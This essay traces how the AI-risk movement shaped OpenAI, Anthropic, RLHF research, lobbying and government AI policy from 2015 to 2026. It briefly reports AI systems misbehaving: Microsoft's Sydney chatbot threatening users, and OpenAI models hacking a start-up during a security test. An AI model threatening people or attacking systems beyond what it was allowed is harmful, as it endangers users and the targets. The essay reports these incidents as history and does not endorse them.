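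OpenAI's founders were thus mainly worried about who would control AI, whereas Yudkowsky worried that nobody would be able to control it, which would leave little reason to prefer one builder to another. They seem to have taken from the movement, or come to share with it, the belief that AI would be immensely powerful, and then planned around a different danger. Within a month of the launch, at least one correspondent warned Musk about this mismatch and sent him a link to an essay by Scott Alexander.

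DeepMind had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX. According to Mallaby, as quoted in the LessWrong review, Hassabis believed that both men had betrayed him by exploiting the plans DeepMind shared there. This is one side's account of a rival, but if it is right, a DeepMind safety meeting helped its guests start a competing laboratory. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful project, and Altman had also proposed a Manhattan Project, but with two such projects there was a race.

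### Computing power and the fight over control

OpenAI's founders had expected to compete on talent. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas come from top people, and that massive clusters of computers help but matter less. But computing power was expensive enough that by September OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft. Under a draft deal Altman sent Musk, OpenAI would pay $10 million for $60 million worth of computing on Microsoft's cloud service and advise Microsoft on what to offer there. The draft's stated aim was to "accelerate the development of deep learning" on Microsoft's systems.

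In 2017 OpenAI's founders changed their minds about computing power. The main source is OpenAI (2024), *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post the company published as part of its legal fight with Musk. The emails in the post are more trustworthy than OpenAI's commentary on them, though OpenAI chose which emails to include.

In June 2017 Sutskever reported that researchers could now spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors, which allowed experiments a hundred times larger. He estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times bigger. A month later he asked to expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. That would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, and thought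 that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware.

Donations could not cover that. Musk had promised to make up whatever was missing from the announced $1 billion. According to another post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from all other donors, including Open Philanthropy. Sutskever's ceiling for the hardware was more than seventy times the combined total of roughly $135 million.

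He also sent Musk a list of what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best AI results every year, a much larger cluster, growth from 55 to 200 staff by January 2020, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Nothing on the list concerns how to make AGI safe. Some of the urgency came from Sutskever's forecast. He wrote that robotics should be completely solved within three years, though it was nowhere near solved by 2020. He also wrote that in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, there would be an actual chance of running an experiment overnight and "waking up to AGI".

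By July the founders agreed that they needed a company that could make a profit. According to Brockman's notes from a meeting on 13 July, Musk said that the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company making both AI and hardware in 2018, and then turn into a government project, with question marks in place of a date.

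Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to get ahead of one company. Less than two years later, its leaders were also worried about China and expected to end up working for a government. The LessWrong reviewer suspects that people in the industry mostly use China to justify a competition they want for less noble reasons. These emails partly fit that suspicion, because Musk had been discussing a new structure with Brockman for at least a week before he sent the article.

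In August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and six weeks of negotiation followed. According to OpenAI, he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between, wrote to Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%. On 15 September Musk registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Zilis's message and the registration are documented, but "absolute control" is OpenAI's description. OpenAI says it refused because one man's control of the technology would have been contrary to the mission.

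In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure unless it merged into Tesla, and in February he resigned as co-chair. Landau-Taylor writes that Musk "allegedly" left because of a conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work. OpenAI's chronology suggests instead that he left because he had lost the fight for control. OpenAI has an interest in that account, but Musk's creation of the new company and Zilis's message also support it.

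That December, again according to OpenAI, Musk told the company to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company inside the nonprofit. Its investors could earn only up to a set multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit was entitled to anything beyond that. The structure was a compromise between the founding promise and the cost of hardware, and it let OpenAI raise far more money than donors had ever offered.

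The movement had little to do with OpenAI's turn to profit, apart from Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant and board seat. The founders sought profit because they expected AGI to be expensive and wanted to be first, and no outside advocate had to persuade them. If the movement helped cause OpenAI's later commercial growth, it did so by contributing to the decision to found OpenAI in 2015, and the people it influenced then made the later choices themselves.

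### The 2026 trial and Musk's concession

Musk's suit over these events went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, he sought $150 billion from OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and others. The jury found that he had missed the legal deadline for suing, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers threw out his claims. He says he will appeal. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding mission, so neither side can cite the verdict as proof of its version of the founding. The case is useful to historians for the emails it brought out and the witnesses' sworn testimony.

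In July 2026, two months after the verdict, The Economist published an interview with Musk by its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he says that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had something close to a monopoly, and that Anthropic later split off from OpenAI and now leads the field. He says these actions had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which "wasn't really my intention".

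The transcript attributes this passage to the interviewer, Minton Beddoes, but the speaker must be Musk. Minton Beddoes did not create OpenAI, and the next remark, "Well, you've certainly joined the club," is plainly addressed to him. The News International also attributes the statement to Musk. *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, The Economist's own article about the interview, omits it. MyJoyOnline reports that Musk gave the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up during a security test, so he was not reacting to that news.

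The remark is valuable because a founder rarely says that his project worked against his own stated aim. But Musk had little to lose by making it, since he had spent two years attacking OpenAI in court and now runs a competitor. He also used the remark to justify joining the race, since it seemed to him that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

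If all roads lead to acceleration, AI would have sped up without OpenAI too, so Musk cannot consistently hold that founding it made much difference. His account is good evidence of what he intended but not much evidence of what would have happened otherwise. He also did not say that the acceleration was harmful. He told Minton Beddoes that some risk remained, but that even if a button could stop AI, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone.

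## Anthropic, grants, recruits and safety research

Musk and Altman took ideas from the AI-risk movement and acted on them in their own way. From 2017 the movement's own donors, researchers and careers advisers took a more direct part in building AI. Most of them gave their reasons at the time, so it is possible to compare what they expected with what happened.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Karnofsky would join the board, where he and one other member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

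Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), which OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication, sets out the reasoning for the grant. The case rested more on the partnership than on the money. Open Philanthropy wanted close ties with a laboratory that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It hoped such ties would help it make safety research more respectable, open up careers in the field, and influence policy if powerful AI came soon. It thought OpenAI would probably matter far more in that event than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk.

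Open Philanthropy also made the grant partly to learn. It wrote that it found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead. It expected that working closely with OpenAI would teach it about the field and leave it better able to react to whatever happened, and it preferred this to backing any one line of research. This recognition of its own ignorance counts against the view that the movement acted because it did not realise how little it knew. But Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether $30 million and a respected donor's endorsement might bring dangerous AI closer.

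Open Philanthropy disclosed its close ties to the people it was funding. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which laboratories led the field. It consulted other laboratories and safety organisations too, but disclosing the conflict of interest did not remove it. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted to be associated with Open Philanthropy. He thought the two organisations were seeking "mutual validation", with OpenAI gaining acceptance as a safety project.

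Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. Outsiders can hardly judge what he achieved there. Someone who reviewed the correspondence and discussed it with him says he kept safety and governance on the agenda and urged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another person recalls an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat led to real improvements, which a confidentiality agreement keeps secret.

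The same reader of the correspondence doubts that the grant sped OpenAI up. The reader thinks that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or its other donors would have given more. But if paid in full, the grant would have been more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million the nonprofit received.

One critic compares this kind of research to drawing from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract a giant investor. On those invented odds, $105 million buys about a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough and $135 million about 74%. The grant's defender replied that OpenAI did not need a breakthrough on that scale, because to replace $30 million it only had to impress someone enough to invest $30 million.

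Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a force for harm, and guessed that without it a similar company would have existed and cared less about the risks. He added that the grant should be judged separately, because much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

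Later that year, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, one commenter called the grant quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made, arguing that making the race 0.001% faster would be an excellent trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. The discussion also includes the caveat that the real speed-up was probably far greater than 0.001%. Another commenter thought the grant had proved worthwhile when OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. Someone replied that the computing power used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of OpenAI's 2023 supply would be about 0.06% of its 2027 supply.

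### Anthropic's founding and its early promises

Anthropic's founders had already done much to build the technology behind ChatGPT. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that made the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and two other founders, Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, were among the main authors on the GPT-3 paper. But Alec Radford, who built the first GPT model, and Ilya Sutskever were at least as important, and neither came from the movement.

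The journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed Amodei in 2019 and later wrote a book about OpenAI, traces part of his interest in language models to safety. He wanted a model that could discuss human values with people, so that they could correct it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to grow the models gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could, then hold the model back and use its lead to make the model safe. But in June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, which Hao says he had not intended.

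Anthropic's founders stressed safety when they explained why they left OpenAI. According to Hao, they had also come to distrust Altman, who they felt had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance while letting dissenters believe they had a say. She thinks Amodei also wanted more control for himself. His team had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. These implied that the cost of competing would keep rising, so a group that wanted its own laboratory had to leave soon, whatever its members thought about racing.

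The movement's wealthiest supporters funded Anthropic's start. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, led a first round of $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to effective altruism, led a second of $580 million in 2022. Most of that money came from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. These investors could believe they were backing the careful alternative to OpenAI. Amazon later invested $8 billion.

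At first Anthropic seemed to hold back. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities work because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Many supporters took these statements to mean that Anthropic would not push the frontier, though it had promised only to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities.

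A month later the press obtained a pitch to investors in which Anthropic proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then available. It later released some features before its rivals, including a version of Claude that could operate a computer. By 2026 even Musk, a competitor, ranked Anthropic first. By then the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short.

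Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, made a long case against Anthropic in 2025, which he warned was not balanced. He thinks its founders did most of their damage before they left OpenAI, by scaling language models when nobody else was prepared to and by publishing papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 that showed competitors how to follow. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, largely because of Amodei's circle.

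His best evidence is Google's response to GPT-3. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research, proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, but its leaders declined until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao also quotes a Chinese researcher who said that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a project without a clear idea of the product. Both examples make it hard to believe that someone else would have built GPT-3 on the same schedule. They are weaker evidence that GPT-3 would otherwise have come several years later, since chips were getting cheaper and Google had invented the underlying design.

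The main reply appeals to hardware overhang. If developers hold back while chips improve, whoever eventually goes ahead can scale up suddenly, and society has less time to adapt to each new level of ability. Christiano thinks this effect was real and guesses that it outweighs all the extra safety work the movement would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. Ellen answers that buying chips also makes them improve, because Nvidia invests and expands to meet demand.

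One of Ellen's critics conceded that the release of GPT-3 sped up AI with no direct benefit to safety, but still preferred that AI progress start earlier and go more slowly. That preference makes sense if researchers can make AI safe only by working with advanced systems. If the important work is theoretical, or if nobody can control such systems at all, as Ellen believes, the speedup took away years without making AI safer.

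Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, defends it on different grounds in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He rejects the idea of a race in which every company would slow down if the others did, because he thinks too many developers don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. If everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly and the companies' remaining staff would be less careful. He also argues that a leading company can invent cheap precautions that others copy, attract recruits by being responsible, and learn what advanced models can do.

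This argument is stronger for 2025 than for 2020. By 2025 several rich companies were competing, whereas in 2020 Google's own head of research could not get a giant language model funded. Karnofsky also has a financial stake in the answer. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, put the Karnofsky family's holding in Anthropic at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky said that the money did not matter much to him, that he did not expect anyone to believe this, and that people should judge his arguments without trusting him.

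### Careers advice and the flow of recruits

The movement also supplied the laboratories with recruits. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, advises people on doing good with their careers and has long encouraged talented graduates to work on AI risk. In notes to a 2023 interview with Karnofsky, it named Open Philanthropy as its largest financial supporter, so the same donor was funding both OpenAI and the advisers whose readers might apply there. Effective altruism's EA Global conferences also put job-seekers in touch with laboratory staff.

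The reason given for sending people to OpenAI was much the same as the reason for the grant. If a few companies were going to build AGI, people who cared about safety should work inside them, where they could also learn the most. The defender of the grant in the 2023 forum discussion thought these recruits mattered far more than the $30 million, and guessed that people with the movement's motives who worked at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. The commenter admitted that this was higher than most people's estimates, but still thought having these people at OpenAI was probably good on balance because of the influence they gained and the safety work they did. The commenter also thought most of them would have gone to OpenAI without the grant.

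Anthropic's founding changed the advice because safety-minded applicants now had an employer that claimed to share their priorities. Prominent people in the movement recommended the company to engineers, and 80,000 Hours was still doing so in 2025. That July, Karnofsky suggested that of every ten talented people focused on safety, eight or nine should join the most responsible company they could find, and one or two might go somewhere more reckless. Wiblin had put to him the opposite argument, that a person who cares about safety can do more good at a careless company, where nobody else will propose even the easiest precautions.

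Karnofsky agreed that a few safety researchers could make a big difference at the worst companies, but he gave several reasons against sending most of them there. People usually do better work among colleagues who share their aims. If the best safety researchers went to the worst companies, responsible companies would lose their advantage in recruiting. Companies also generally want somebody working on safety, so when their safety staff leave, they move people over from capabilities. A safety researcher who joins may therefore free someone else for capabilities work. If he is right about this, the old case for sending safety researchers to OpenAI is weaker, and even those who never worked on capabilities may have sped up that work.

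Neither version of the advice told people to avoid leading AI companies altogether. Ellen and others wanted it to, but they have not persuaded the main advisers.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the first model by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

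Christiano had proposed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a safety method. In 2017 he, Amodei, Brown and others published a successful version, in which people trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games by judging less than 1% of what the systems did. Christiano expected the simple method to fail once AI systems did things that people could not evaluate. He wanted to get it working so that researchers could study that failure and test remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges. At the time most researchers thought training on costly human judgments was impractical. A team at OpenAI made it work on language models in 2019, and some of the people involved went on to use it in products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. By 2023 RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4 and Claude.

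Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended this work and later added an estimate of how much it had accelerated AI. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But he called his estimates wild guesses, and he was judging the effect of his own work.

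The estimate is low because he thinks RLHF mattered little commercially at first. Companies could have got most of the benefit by training models to imitate good written answers, and others would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He also thinks safety research accidentally adds less to capabilities than people in the movement claim, because few people do it and they aren't trying to advance capabilities.

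Oliver, Christiano's main critic in the discussion, thought the release of ChatGPT had been worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. More than a year after GPT-3, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. Christiano attributed the excitement over ChatGPT to its free, convenient chat window and to how little people had noticed AI's progress since GPT-3. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

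Oliver and Christiano came closer once they agreed on what they were counting. Oliver put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that as plausible. He thought a rise of that size might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Oliver replied that money following ChatGPT was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, so it might count three to five times as much. By Christiano's conversion, that money would bring AGI forward by 3 to 10 weeks. These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the dispute was over RLHF's share of them.

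Within weeks, in February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically and threatened users. Oliver argued that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was not a viable product. If so, Christiano was wrong that imitation would have done nearly as well as RLHF. But Oliver was relying on an outside writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. The comparison between OpenAI's own models is also hard to interpret, because a version trained with RLHF may have differed from its predecessor in other ways.

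Another commenter argued that Christiano's work did no good if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that he was to blame for the acceleration if they would not have. Christiano replied that most research only makes things happen sooner, which can still matter a great deal, so the benefit of having RLHF early has to be weighed against the harm. That reply is sound, but whether the net effect was good still depends on how much safety researchers gained from having it early. He says that RLHF removed everyday failures that would otherwise have distracted them, and let them build realistic examples of harder ones.

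Oliver also recalled warning colleagues for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He remembered Christiano doubting this, on the grounds that capabilities researchers would already have been working on the obstacle if it were so important. Oliver said he might be misremembering. If he is right, the people working on RLHF had heard about the danger in advance and were not convinced.

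Christiano's figure of a few days is hard to reconcile with the forum commenter's estimate that the movement's recruits to OpenAI sped AI up by six months to three years. If individual effects add up, a six-month speedup would require about 45 people who each sped AI up by four days, and a three-year speedup would require about 270. Christiano guessed that fewer than 100 people in the world had an effect as large as his.

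## Public warnings, the OpenAI board and lobbying governments

For most of its history, the AI-risk movement avoided newspapers and politicians. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, its members worried that attention might set off a race towards superintelligence. Bostrom's bestseller played a part in OpenAI's founding, which suggests the worry was reasonable. ChatGPT then made AI a public subject anyway, and from 2023 many members signed open letters, drafted laws and lobbied officials. Their audiences were now voters and governments, rather than the investors and engineers of 2010 to 2015. Unlike most voters, a government could start a very large AI laboratory.

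### A forecast about governments

Landau-Taylor predicted in January 2025 that the lobbying would backfire as the earlier warnings had. If campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future and is too dangerous to leave to private companies, he thinks the government will develop it for military use, as it has done with every powerful new technology for a century. The researchers now at AI companies would move to military laboratories and continue their work, still talking about safety.

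Landau-Taylor assumes that officials will believe the part of the warning about power and discount the part about danger. OpenAI's founders did roughly that in 2015, so this attention hazard is real. He also assumes that governments fund decisive technologies and do not restrain them, which is too strong. After biologists raised the alarm in 1974 about splicing genes between organisms, the US National Institutes of Health imposed strict rules on the research it funded. Since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that use gene-edited embryos. Neither technology looked likely to win a war, though, so Landau-Taylor could fairly reply that officials will see AI as more like the atom bomb.

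He also makes two predictions that don't quite match. In one passage he says regulation would "just shift the same AI research" from companies to the government, and in another he says the campaigners are about to accelerate it. A shift could still raise the risk, for instance by making the work secret, but that would be a different kind of backfire from speeding it up. One of his readers pointed out that the world spends very little on AI safety compared with capabilities. A government that came to care about both could therefore multiply safety spending far more easily than capabilities spending.

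### The 1939 letter and the German bomb

The obvious precedent is the letter Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had drafted it with help from two colleagues. Einstein told President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

Roosevelt heard the letter's contents in October and set up a committee, which approved $6,000 for experiments, but not much followed. Historians usually give more weight to British work. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium. A British committee concluded in 1941 that such a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time for the war. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research,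 took that conclusion to Roosevelt in October 1941 and got approval for a much larger effort. The US Army took charge the following year. The letter probably brought forward some early reactor research but had little effect on when the bomb was ready.

The German programme that Szilard feared did exist. In April 1939 two Hamburg chemists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German war ministry that the first country to use nuclear explosives would have an unsurpassable advantage. The German army started a project that year. But early in 1942 its weapons office judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the work. The project stayed small and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Historians still argue about why, though few doubt that Germany was years from a weapon. Thomas Powers argues that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist,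 held the project back on purpose. Most others, including Mark Walker, think the authorities kept it small because of cost and time.

Allied investigators learned from captured papers in late 1944 that Germany was not close to building a bomb, but the American project continued. Szilard tried and failed in 1945 to prevent the use of the bomb on Japanese cities. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would not succeed.

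Szilard wanted to keep Hitler from having the only bomb, and the letter did not backfire on that goal. It made a German monopoly no more likely, and nobody in 1939 could know how the German project would go. The letter probably had little effect, because the British work would likely have led to an American programme at about the same time, though someone who wanted a world without nuclear weapons might say it pushed in the wrong direction.

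The precedent also supports Landau-Taylor's argument less than one might expect. Harteck and Groth told the German government what Einstein told the American one, and Germany decided against a large programme in the middle of the war. Governments seem to fund a decisive technology when they think it will arrive in time and they can afford it. A narrower version of Landau-Taylor's argument still holds: once a government takes up a technology, the people who warned about it have no say in when the work stops.

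### The pause letter and the first government responses

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

No leading laboratory paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing an existing plan and criticizing the letter. In November he told the Financial Times that work on GPT-5 was under way. Musk had registered a rival company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out, so its launch that July was not a backfire. ChatGPT also already had an enormous audience, so not many investors can have learned from the letter that AI was important. The letter did not stop any training,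 and there is no good evidence that it sped anything up.

Its influence on governments is harder to judge, since officials were reacting to ChatGPT and to several warnings at once. In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. President Biden had just ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test models. Christiano, who had proposed RLHF, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

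Campaigners had hoped for these results, though Britain also promised £225 million for an AI supercomputer at the time of the summit. The results were fragile. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and by that summer both governments had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The institutes test models by agreement with the companies and cannot block a release. They are a modest success for the movement, and they count against the forecast, because two governments responded to warnings partly by paying people to look for dangers.

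Public warnings have produced opponents of AI as well as builders. Transformer reports that John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* in 2023. He now runs a nonprofit that explains the danger of AI to ordinary people. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public outreach and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about people burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the wording.

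In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer notes that decades of stark climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if they reliably radicalized people. One alleged attacker is weak evidence either way, but further attacks could easily discredit the cause.

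### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The four directors who made the decision were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and taken Karnofsky's place on the board, and McCauley also had ties to effective altruism. In a letter, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever changed sides and signed it. Within five days Altman agreed to return, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

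Landau-Taylor calls this the movement's failed attempt to eject Altman and suggests that Toner may have instigated it. He gives no evidence for Toner's role, and he is hostile to everyone involved. The directors' motives remain in dispute. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board found that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI never published the full review. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. The two accounts are compatible if the directors mainly objected to a chief executive they could not trust to keep them informed, about safety or anything else.

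Whatever the motive, the result was bad for the movement, which by the end of that November had lost the voice in OpenAI's decisions that came with Open Philanthropy's grant. The promise in OpenAI's founding documents that a nonprofit board could overrule its executives also became much less credible, since the staff and the main investor had publicly overruled the board. Sutskever and the other leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI left in May 2024, and the company broke up the team. In June Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, adding another laboratory to the field.

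The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman is the clearest backfire of the movement's public period, at least if the directors' goal was to keep the company under the board's control. The movement lost a means of restraint that it might have needed later, though there is little sign that the episode made AI arrive sooner. Toner's influence might have ended soon anyway, because Altman had reportedly been trying to get her off the board before she voted to dismiss him. Poor execution was also partly to blame. The directors dismissed a popular chief executive without preparing the staff, Microsoft or the public, and then could not explain themselves.

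### SB 1047 and the money that followed

The movement tried legislation in California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was among its sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for outside audits, and the state could have sued them over disasters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

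When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a milder bill that drew on their report. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require audits or create new liability for disasters. New York enacted a similar law, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores, that December. The failed bill seems to have helped, because California would probably not have passed SB 53 so soon without the fight over SB 1047.

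The same fight also provoked opposition. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and other investors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes its model, taken from the cryptocurrency industry, of raising a very large sum, punishing candidates who favour strict rules, and spreading the rest among friends in both parties. The fund spent $8 million against its most prominent target, Bores, who was running for Congress. Public First, a rival fund whose donors include Dario Amodei, spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost his primary in June 2026.

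The attack on Bores then backfired on the people behind it. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), it mobilized supporters of regulation, and Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. According to HR NEWS's summary of Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis of campaign records, the two sides spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

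In November, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. For Leading the Future, 41 of 48 won, but its higher win rate means little because many of its candidates held safe seats and had no record on AI. The movement also can't claim that the public shares its priorities. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but people complained most about data centres, electricity bills and jobs. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) credits Democratic victories in several states to anger at data centres and big technology companies. In a poll cited by Transformer, extinction ranked last among people's worries about AI.

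This popularity could become a problem. Anton Leicht, a commentator whom Transformer interviewed, fears that a broad populist campaign would drop catastrophic risk in favour of causes that attract more support, such as bans on data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whoever takes part. It is not yet clear which of them is right. The campaigners have so far won two weak state laws and no federal ones, and a spokesman for Leading the Future points out that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. The industry spending prompted by their lobbying is a drawback, but it has not so far undone the laws they won.

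### Washington, Beijing and talk of a race

The best support for Landau-Taylor's forecast is the language American officials now use. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A year later Trump created the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI, which officials also compared to the Manhattan Project. In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026, when the laboratories were asking for restraint, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. If China pulled ahead, he said, "then nothing else matters," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That November the Pentagon's AI office was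 renamed the Super Intelligence Office, and its chief promised "decisive military superiority across every domain," according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

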